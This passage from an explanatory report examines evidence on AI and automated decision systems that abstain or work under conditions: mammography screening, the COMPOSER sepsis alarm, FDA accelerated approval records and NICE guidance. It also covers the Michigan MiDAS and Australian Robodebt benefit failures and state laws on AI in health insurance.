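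The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the AI also helped them detect cancers. MASAI didn't use decision referral, so it doesn't test whether leaving scans unlabelled helps.

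HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93 in total. The trial established that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

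The panel also gives MASAI's detection rates, 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have been diagnosed before the next screening. If the same is true in Germany, finding one more cancer per 1,000 women at screening will reduce interval cancers by much less than one per 1,000.

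### A sepsis alarm that returns "indeterminate"

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible sepsis, but most alerts are false, and staff learn to ignore them. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a system designed to reduce false alarms by withholding its prediction when a patient's data look unfamiliar.

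Every hour, COMPOSER takes 40 routine items such as heart rate, blood test results and age. It gives less weight to old measurements and condenses the data into a short numerical profile. It then uses a form of conformal prediction, with the limit set at 5%, to check whether the profile fits either of two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the profile fits neither, the result is "indeterminate"; otherwise, the system calculates a risk score.

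The benefits office's version of this method sends a claim that fits both answers to a caseworker. COMPOSER still scores patients who fit both answers, so it abstains only on unfamiliar cases, not close ones.

Shashikumar and colleagues also chose the stored profiles instead of drawing them at random. They tried different limits on missing data and prediction error, and kept the collection that scored best on a measure penalising missed sepsis more than false alarms. The 5% setting is therefore not a guaranteed error limit, and COMPOSER abstained in far more than 5% of assessments. The table shows the share of hourly assessments that were indeterminate in records from two US health systems.

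| Unit | Patients without sepsis | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

The system reassesses patients every hour, so an abstention rarely lasts. In the typical group of patients, only 1.1% of those with sepsis had indeterminate results throughout the hours when an alarm would have been useful.

In intensive care at a hospital system that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network using the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is a drop from about six false alarms an hour to fewer than one. But COMPOSER also processes its inputs differently from the simpler network, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to abstention.

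The figures are also hard to reconcile. If false alarms fell by 85% and the number of correct alarms stayed the same, the share of alarms that were correct should have risen from 23% to about two thirds, but the paper gives 24.3%. Either COMPOSER also raised far fewer correct alarms, or the two figures are based on different ways of counting alarms.

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest separating out patients with incomplete data, since a doctor could order more blood tests for them. They also propose tracking the abstention rate weekly, since a sudden rise would suggest that the system needs retraining.

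### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

UC San Diego Health switched on COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

When a patient's score passed the threshold, an alert appeared the next time a nurse opened the chart. The nurse could reply that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses received 235 alerts a month, fewer than two each, and chose to notify a doctor in over half of cases. Neither an indeterminate result nor a low score triggered an alert, so a nurse who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the system had found a low risk or had been unable to assess the patient.

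| Outcome | Before | Expected after launch without COMPOSER | Actual after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Patients who got enough fluids in time | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Transfers to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The middle column shows what a statistical model predicted would have happened otherwise, based on earlier trends, the season, and patients' age and health. The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant except for transfers. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than predicted (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths in five months.

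More than half of that reduction comes from an increase in deaths that the model predicted but that didn't happen. The actual death rate fell by only 0.8 points, or about 9 patients. An increase was plausible because the five months included a winter, when sepsis tends to be deadlier. But the estimate depends on the accuracy of the prediction, which couldn't be checked against another emergency department without COMPOSER.

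Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Surveys and training sessions during the six months of preparation for the launch may also have made staff more alert to sepsis, with or without the software. Boussina and colleagues found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse had notified a doctor, but nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who looked most ill. The study didn't cover patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

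UC San Diego Health has since extended COMPOSER to its inpatient wards, according to HealthITAnalytics. A search in October 2026 found no newer figures on deaths.

### A second check for uncertain scores

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a later version of COMPOSER in which a language model reads the doctors' and nurses' notes whenever the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75. COMPOSER used to decide these close cases by itself. The language model extracts symptoms, and a separate calculation ranks sepsis against other illnesses that resemble it. For these cases, an alarm goes off only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 always trigger an alarm.

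They ran the new version in both emergency departments in May and June 2024 and compared it with the old one on 754 visits.

| | COMPOSER | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Alarms that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per day in a 20-bed unit | 16 | 4 |

The old version raised an alarm at every score above 0.6. Now a score of 0.7 triggers an alarm only if the notes support it, and a score of 0.55 can trigger one if the notes are worrying. This may be how the system cut false alarms without missing more sepsis. When the language model checked the notes for signs of sepsis but not of similar illnesses, 36.3% of alarms were correct.

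Some of the remaining false alarms may have been useful. Two clinicians from the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The study measured only the accuracy of the new version's alarms, so it is still unknown whether that version saves more lives.

### How much of the benefit comes from abstaining

None of these studies compared the same system with and without abstention on patients in routine care. The German study compared using an AI that labels 58% of scans to using no AI, and the first San Diego study compared having an alarm to having none. COMPOSER-LLM handles uncertain cases differently from its predecessor, but it also uses the notes, which may explain the whole improvement.

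Measuring abstention's effect on deaths would be very hard. If abstention accounted for a quarter of COMPOSER's estimated benefit, or about half a percentage point, a randomised trial would need roughly 56,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Enrolling that many would take almost 40 years at the rate the two emergency departments saw such patients.

The effect on alarms is much easier to measure. A hospital could have COMPOSER calculate a risk score for indeterminate patients too, hide the score from staff, and check later which of the withheld alarms would have been correct. In Germany, the AI already scores the scans it leaves unlabelled, so researchers could count how many women just below the upper threshold had cancer and how many healthy women a lower threshold would have flagged.

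## Approval records: whether the conditions of conditional approval are met

Hospitals often start using a product before anyone has done the study needed to establish its value, on the understanding that the study will follow. For medicines, public records show whether it did. US regulators publish the date and outcome of each approval granted on this basis, and researchers have traced these approvals back to 1992.

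The figures apply only partly to AI recommendations. A drug stays the same while its maker tests it, but a supplier can update an AI system halfway through a study. Cancer researchers may have to wait years to see how long patients live, whereas a benefits office could find out within months how many people's benefits it wrongly stopped. An office therefore shouldn't expect the same failure rates or delays. But AI suppliers, like drug makers, have less incentive to finish a study once their product is on sale, because it earns money either way. These approvals also cover a product for a given use, so they resemble the managers' decision to adopt a system more than a caseworker's decision on one claim.

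### Approval on a substitute measure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS crisis, when long trials were delaying access to new drugs. It lets a company sell a drug based on evidence from a surrogate measure, such as how often tumours shrink, if the FDA considers that evidence reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, meaning that patients live longer, feel better or function better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it for that use if the trial fails, without affecting the drug's other approved uses.

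An AI supplier might use how often its system agrees with caseworkers' past decisions as a surrogate, but the benefits office wants to know whether fewer people lose money they are entitled to.

Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, describes a recent case. In June 2020 the FDA approved Zepzelca for patients whose lung cancer had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy, because the drug shrank tumours. The confirmatory trial randomly assigned 724 patients to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose combined with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with chemotherapy. The maker announced these results in June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September, more than six years after granting it. Zepzelca alone caused fewer severe side effects (in 35% of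 patients, compared with 64%), so some people who took it in those years may have been spared them, but the trial gave no evidence that they lived longer.

### What became of 167 cancer approvals

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) tracks 167 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs granted from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 of them (61%) had become regular approvals, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still open. The median time was 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Both medians leave out the open cases, which makes the process look quicker than it is.

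Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because no confirmatory data arrived. In total, 124 approvals, or 74%, ended with evidence for or against the drug. In the benefits office example, adopting a rule before its study was better than waiting only if the study had more than a 76% chance of being finished. The rate for cancer drugs is just below that, although some of the 34 open cases will still produce evidence.

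Conversion to regular approval often doesn't prove that a drug helps patients. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* that only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions showed longer survival. Just 35 of the trials had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

Cancer drug approvals that lack evidence of a survival benefit when converted to regular approval seldom gain it later. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 converted approvals, 25 of which had shown a survival benefit by the time of conversion. After a median of five more years, another seven had.

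*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* covers approvals from 2013 to 2017. Of the 46 with more than five years of follow-up, 20 (43%) had a confirmed benefit in survival or quality of life, 19 had improved neither, and 7 had no results yet. The FDA based 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval on surrogate measures, so a manufacturer could often meet the condition with the same kind of evidence that had supported the accelerated approval.

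A drug may be useful even if its trial shows no survival benefit, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes the difference between the groups harder to see. An office can avoid this problem more easily than a cancer researcher can. It should ask the supplier for the number of wrongful stops, because a request to "confirm the system's accuracy" may produce only a bigger comparison with old decisions.

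### What early access gained, and for whom

The case for conditional approval is that some patients would have died waiting for the trial. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that early access added about 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months per patient, among people insured by Medicare, the US programme for those aged 65 and over. It covered 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 and about 179,000 patients who took the drugs before the FDA had made a final decision.

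Three approvals, for one melanoma treatment and two lung cancer treatments, account for 68% of the gain. About 48% of patients took a drug for a use with no survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval. Among patients who got early access in 2020, 26% took a drug for a use that later lost its approval. Four of the 90 approvals appear to have shortened lives.

Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year of life gained was $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs. These estimates come from a model that extends survival curves from trial results and counts no gain where nobody had measured survival, so it could miss some benefits.

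Supporters of the programme usually cite a larger total. AJMC's *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* reports that about 911,000 patients gained an estimated 263,000 years of life, or 148,000 to 368,000 under different assumptions. Johnson & Johnson's *How the FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Extended Cancer Survival* discloses that the company, which sells cancer drugs, paid for that research. The gain is about three and a half months per patient, which is less than in Naci and colleagues' more critical study. The two studies cover different patients, but both found a gain, so the claim that early access lengthened lives overall doesn't depend on industry-funded research.

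The FDA could have guessed some of the failures. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues rated the trials behind each approval on a European scale of clinical benefit, using only what was known at the time. Approvals with a low rating had 4.6 times the odds of later withdrawal. Two thirds of the rated approvals had a low rating, so refusing all of them would also have kept out many drugs that the FDA later confirmed. Setting stricter conditions for low-rated approvals would have made more sense than setting the same conditions for all.

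### AI products in the English health service

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on what to use, has a form of conditional approval that covers AI. The aims listed in NICE's *Early value assessment interim statement* include getting useful products to patients earlier and checking that the expected benefits appear. A committee can recommend a product for use for a limited time while its maker collects more evidence, recommend it for research only, or not recommend it. Health service bodies don't have to pay for a product that NICE recommends this way.

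NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, which sets out the current process, makes early use depend on whether hospitals can manage its clinical, financial and organisational risks. This is a different test from how good the evidence is, so two products with equally limited evidence can get different decisions if mistakes by one are easier to catch.

*UK's NICE easing into artificial intelligence for stroke* (McCarty, 2024) reports that in January 2024 NICE endorsed two AI products that help diagnose strokes. The endorsement applies only under a plan for collecting evidence, and the makers must produce the data that would allow unlimited use.

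NICE has also issued draft guidance in favour of AI for contouring, the step before radiotherapy in which staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan. In Vivo's *AI Medical Imaging And Radiotherapy First For UK's NICE* reports that NICE favours the software because it shortens planning and leaves clinicians more time for patients and complex cases. Clinicians can also see and correct a badly drawn outline, which makes the risk of early use easier to manage.

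Restricting a product to research is harder once hospitals are using it, because a committee then has to ask some of them to stop using it outside studies. In September 2023, NICE published an early value assessment of AI software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. Richmond (2023), a consultant, asked in the commentary *Is NICE right on what needs to be undertaken* whether NICE's recommendations would delay the use of AI at a time when radiologists were scarce. By then, over 200 AI algorithms had the CE mark for sale in Europe, and many were already in use.

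Searches in October 2026 found no report that the promised evidence on the stroke products had arrived, and no case of NICE changing its guidance on an AI product because of such evidence. *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a conference abstract on NICE's work in this field, concludes that the guidance and the technologies "appear positive but lack evidence". NICE's scheme is a good source of wording for conditions on AI, but for now only the drug records here show whether makers meet such conditions.

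### A named study that has already started

A condition binds only if it names the study, sets a deadline, ends the permission by default, and gives somebody the power to enforce it. The drug records allow at least a rough test of each of these requirements.

Studies that have been promised but not started tend to be late. The table combines the counts and times from the two cohort papers on approvals up to 2022, excluding approvals that are still open.

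| | Confirmatory trial under way at approval | No trial under way |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals converted or withdrawn | 100 | 33 |
| Withdrawn | 19 (19%) | 12 (36%) |
| Median time to conversion | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| Median time to withdrawal | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |

Starting the trial early probably helps because patients have less reason to join once their doctor can prescribe the drug. The benefits office would have the same problem if it moved every claimant to a new rule at once. But makers may also start trials sooner for drugs they believe in, which would produce some of the same pattern. The difference in withdrawal rates was no longer statistically significant after Tibau and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

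Congress responded in December 2022 with a law letting the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way when it grants the approval. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the FDA interprets "under way" to mean that the trial has a realistic completion date, evidence of progress towards it, and a first enrolled patient. Drug makers must also report progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

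The FDA can make exceptions. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known living patients in the United States. The maker had planned to fund the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive with the approval, and had until early 2026 to start enrolling patients. A strict rule might have prevented both the approval and the trial. It is too early to know how often such exceptions succeed. The cohorts in the table end just as the law begins, so we can't tell from them whether the law has sped anything up.

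NICE's plans are looser. They list the main gaps in the evidence, the outcomes to measure, ongoing studies and possible sources of data, and NICE says they include how real-world studies "could" fill the gaps. Makers can see from this what they need to find out, but the suggested studies have no start date.

### A deadline, and what happens when it passes

Drug makers often miss their deadlines. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their original completion dates. The problem also occurs outside accelerated approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports on Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that the maker run a 300-patient safety study. By autumn 2025 the maker had enrolled 21 patients. Liver damage was one of the things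 the study was supposed to measure, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases possibly or probably linked to the drug.

If a drug maker misses the deadline for confirmatory data, an accelerated approval continues unless the FDA acts, so the maker loses very little by delaying. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2016. Patients in the trials reached less than 1% of the normal level of a muscle protein, although key FDA staff thought at least 10% was needed to predict a benefit. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the maker failed to produce the confirmatory data on time and still sells the drug.

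A conditional approval could instead expire unless someone renews it. Naci and colleagues calculated that if early access had lasted only 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, Medicare would have paid about $179,000 per year of life gained instead of $263,000.

A rigid expiry date would do harm too. A quarter of the approvals that the FDA converted with proof of longer survival took 3.4 years or more to convert. If every approval had lapsed after three years, patients would have lost access to some of the best drugs in the programme while the trials were still running. An approver can reduce this harm by granting an extension only if the maker asks for one and shows that the study is making progress.

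### Someone able to end the permission

Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The earlier record supported critics who say that permission is hard to take back. Most makers gave up the approval voluntarily when the FDA asked. Withdrawals began to increase before the 2022 law gave the FDA a faster procedure, so its willingness to ask seems to have mattered at least as much as its legal powers.

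Withdrawals have also become faster. One analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite puts the average time to withdrawal at 9.5 years for 1992–2013 and 3.2 years for 2014–2024. Part of that drop may be an artefact, since an approval from 2020 can appear in the figures only if it was withdrawn within four years. Researchers disagree about whether conversions have become faster too. The same analysis found that the time to conversion fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, while AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years among approvals from 2013 to 2017.

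Only three drugmakers have contested the withdrawal of an approval. The process took 11 months for Avastin as a breast cancer treatment, even though four confirmatory trials had failed, and 30 months for Makena, which was meant to prevent premature births. It took seven months for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, under the new procedure, but one case is too few to show that the procedure shortened the process.

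Cases are harder when the results are unclear. In 2024, Ocaliva, a liver drug, failed to reduce deaths and transplants in its confirmatory trials, but it looked better in a comparison with the records of untreated patients. The FDA refused regular approval and left the drug on the market while it considered more data. This was an abstention, and the fallback was that patients kept taking a drug already linked to serious liver injuries. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems and asked the maker to withdraw the drug.

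An approver can also choose not to enforce its conditions. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. Children who received it improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points on placebo. The FDA still granted regular approval for children who could walk, partly because families valued improvements on other measures. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded a halt to shipments. Parents campaigned against the halt, and the FDA let treatment resume for children who could walk. By the time an approver has doubts, the product already has users who will defend it, some of whom may be right.

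Someone other than the approver can control the funding. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm on weak evidence, the agency that runs Medicare tied payment for it and similar drugs to the collection of further evidence. In an office, the finance director could do the same by paying for an AI system one year at a time.

The benefits office could write all four parts into its approval of the new earnings rule:

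- **Study:** From 1 January, half of the claimants, chosen by lot, move to the three-month average. An analyst who doesn't work for the supplier compares wrongful stops and overpayments in the two halves, and she has access to the data before the first claimant moves.
- **Deadline:** She reports by 30 November.
- **Default:** On 31 December, the payment software returns everyone to the monthly rule unless the head of the office has signed a renewal.
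- **Enforcement:** The head of the office may extend the trial once, for three months, after publishing the reason. The supplier has no say in the decision, and the payments team can switch the rule off without its help.

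## Case reports: automated decisions on benefits and medical cover

In the invented benefits office, the payments team can switch off the new earnings rule at any time. Michigan's unemployment agency could also have switched off its fraud software at any time, but it took 22 months to do so, from October 2013 to August 2015. In that period the software produced tens of thousands of fraud findings. Many relied on wage records that, like the cleaner's payroll feed, didn't show when the person did the work.

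### Michigan: averaged wages and unanswered letters

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared employers' wage reports with people's benefit claims. When the two didn't match, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If she missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that she had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she hadn't given false information on purpose. MiDAS then demanded the overpayment back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency could take the money from her tax refunds and wages.

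MiDAS followed fixed decision trees that the agency had supplied and didn't use machine learning. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It had no confidence score to compare with a threshold like the benefits office's 80%.

When employers reported wages by the quarter, the agency often spread the total evenly over all 13 weeks, which was weak evidence of what someone earned in any given week. Suppose a worker earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her $600 a week for the whole quarter, so she seems to have worked while claiming. The agency also treated a failure to reply to its letters as proof of intent, although people miss letters for many reasons and MiDAS could not assess intent.

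Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who sued, had moved house before the letters went out. The agency billed her $32,748 for an overpayment of $9,355, and MiDAS collected $5,983.71 of it. A witness for the agency thought that an examiner had made the findings against her, but they were marked as automatic in the log, with status changes seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Mendyk accepted that she had reported the wrong wages, which she said was a mistake, and later signed a judgment admitting fraud.

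Several people could have stopped MiDAS or limited what it did. The consulting firm CSG had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions, which an examiner would review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so even this design made rejecting a proposal harder than accepting it. The agency let MiDAS decide alone. The agency did adopt CSG's advice to average earnings, which CSG had meant for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures.

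Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees for fraud, according to a 2021 opinion in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the authority to change the system. She turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. When the U.S. Department of Labor warned her the next month that an automated system may not make such findings, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules.

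### What the reversals in Michigan mean

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first decided | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
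| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The better-known 93% figure comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 findings, which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019).

Fraud findings held up more often in cases that had gone to an investigator, but the agency didn't choose those cases at random, so the investigators may not be the reason. Even in those cases, 44% of the findings failed, perhaps partly because staff could make them by applying the same decision trees as the computer.

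A reversal doesn't always mean the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency said most of the people concerned had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. In other cases, the agency lacked proof. An earlier release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, and it reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. The benefits office would record many of these cases as abstentions, because nobody had established which weeks the person worked.

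The state refunded more than $20.8 million and, as the Associated Press (2017) reported, dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A new state law banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state. The state settled a class action for $20 million that autumn, according to Bridge Michigan. The wait for the settlement lasted nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

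Claimants had less success against individual officials. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled that two officials, Moffet-Massey and Geskey, were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. The agency had sent each plaintiff notices and offered an appeal before it took any money, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that this procedure was unlawful.

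### Australia: a year's income, divided evenly

The Robodebt scheme, run by Australia's Department of Human Services, looked for benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, APRA. The scheme used simple division, not machine learning, to spread a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the year. It then compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then truthfully reported no wages for the other six would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

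Averaging gives the right answer for somebody with the same pay all year, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often have irregular work. In her preface, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry into the scheme, called the method "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Ministers could have stopped it earlier. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses them of ignoring public servants and legal experts, though this statement comes from their political opponents. Community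 Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members also rejected averaging in numerous cases. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept using averaging for everyone else.

The department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry. These figures don't give an error rate. In 2020 the government cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging, including any that happened to be correct. The New Daily (2023) puts that year's class-action settlement at A$1.2 billion. SBS's *The Robodebt inquiry made this 'reluctant' call on victims' compensation* reports that Holmes thought a separate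 compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended higher welfare payments instead.

### Where someone could have declined

The table is a reconstruction that applies the benefits office's options to the two schemes, with hindsight the officials didn't have.

| Step | Michigan | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the system | Rejection: MiDAS may not decide what a person intended | Rejection: averaged income alone may not establish a debt |
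| Assessing a case | Abstention condition: no finding without wages for each week | Abstention condition: no debt without income for each fortnight |
| Getting no reply | Referral: a named member of staff tries to reach the claimant | Referral: the same, with extra help for people who can't answer letters |
| Collecting the money | Conditional approval: no collection while an appeal is open | Conditional approval: the same |
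| Seeing the results | Rejection of the whole class once checks find too many errors | Rejection of the whole class once the tribunal keeps overturning debts |

Michigan later adopted some of these measures. Under the agreement described in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency has to obtain wage records it can match to a particular week and delay debt collection during appeals. Trained staff already had to review every potential fraud case.

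The weekly-wage condition alone would have made a large difference, because averaged wages account for 72% of the 6,872 reversals. That is about 4,900 cases, or roughly a third of the 14,454 that the agency had reviewed in that batch. But employers were often slow to supply weekly figures, so the condition would also have held back some correct findings and left real overpayments unrecovered. Waiting for proof is still preferable, because a wrong fraud finding could do more harm than a missed overpayment, costing the claimant up to four times the alleged amount in penalties.

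Both schemes became famous because they failed. They show that a government can act on a weak inference for years while people with good reasons to reject it go unheard. They are not a basis for estimating how often this happens, because governments don't hold royal commissions into software that works or whose failures go unnoticed.

### Medical cover: the patient waits while the insurer decides

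When the benefits office abstains, it can keep paying the cleaner, but when a health insurer abstains, the patient goes without care because the insurer usually isn't paying for the treatment yet. Utilization review is how US insurers decide whether to pay for what a doctor has recommended. It includes prior authorization, in which the doctor must ask the insurer before treating the patient, and checks on continuing care and on claims for care already given.

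*Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) cites a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 68% said they were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 12% to deny them.

The number of wrong denials is hard to estimate because few patients appeal. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023. About 82% of appeals succeeded. For example, a plan might deny 70 of 1,000 requests, and patients might appeal seven of those denials and win six. If every successful appeal corrects a wrong denial, between 6 and 69 of the 70 denials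 could be wrong, depending on the 63 that nobody contested. But a successful appeal may not mean the original denial was wrong, because some appeals add documents that the first reviewer never saw.

These figures don't separate AI from people and older software, which also make many mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) found little concrete evidence of how well insurers' AI tools work. It also warns that human reviewers may lack time and expertise, and that some may be under pressure to follow the system. If an AI tool has already selected the evidence and summarised the file, a doctor can sign a denial in good faith without seeing the fact that would have changed her mind. The file may also be incomplete. For example, a tool that estimates when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely has data on whether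 anybody at home can look after the patient.

### State laws in October 2026

Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), but more than a dozen states have rules on using AI in insurance decisions. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven laws passed in 2026 and when each takes effect.

| State | Starting date | Status on 7 October 2026 |
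|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | In force |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | In force |
| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | In force |
| Colorado, Georgia, Utah | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | Not yet in force |

Arizona, California, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas had acted earlier. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that bills in Louisiana and New Hampshire failed.

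State laws differ in what they restrict. Alabama's prohibits coverage decisions made by AI alone and requires insurers to disclose when they use AI in a review (Becker's, *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*). Mondaq describes a similar ban in Nebraska. Under Maryland's law, the insurance commissioner receives quarterly reports on whether insurers used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. Georgia's law expressly permits insurers to automate tasks (The National Law Review, *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws*, 2026).

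Federal pressure may weaken these laws. At the end of 2025, the White House told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. Some legal scholars doubt that the administration can override state laws without Congress. States also have no power over health plans that employers fund themselves, as the law professor Daniel Schwarcz told PYMNTS.

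### The system may approve but must refer a denial

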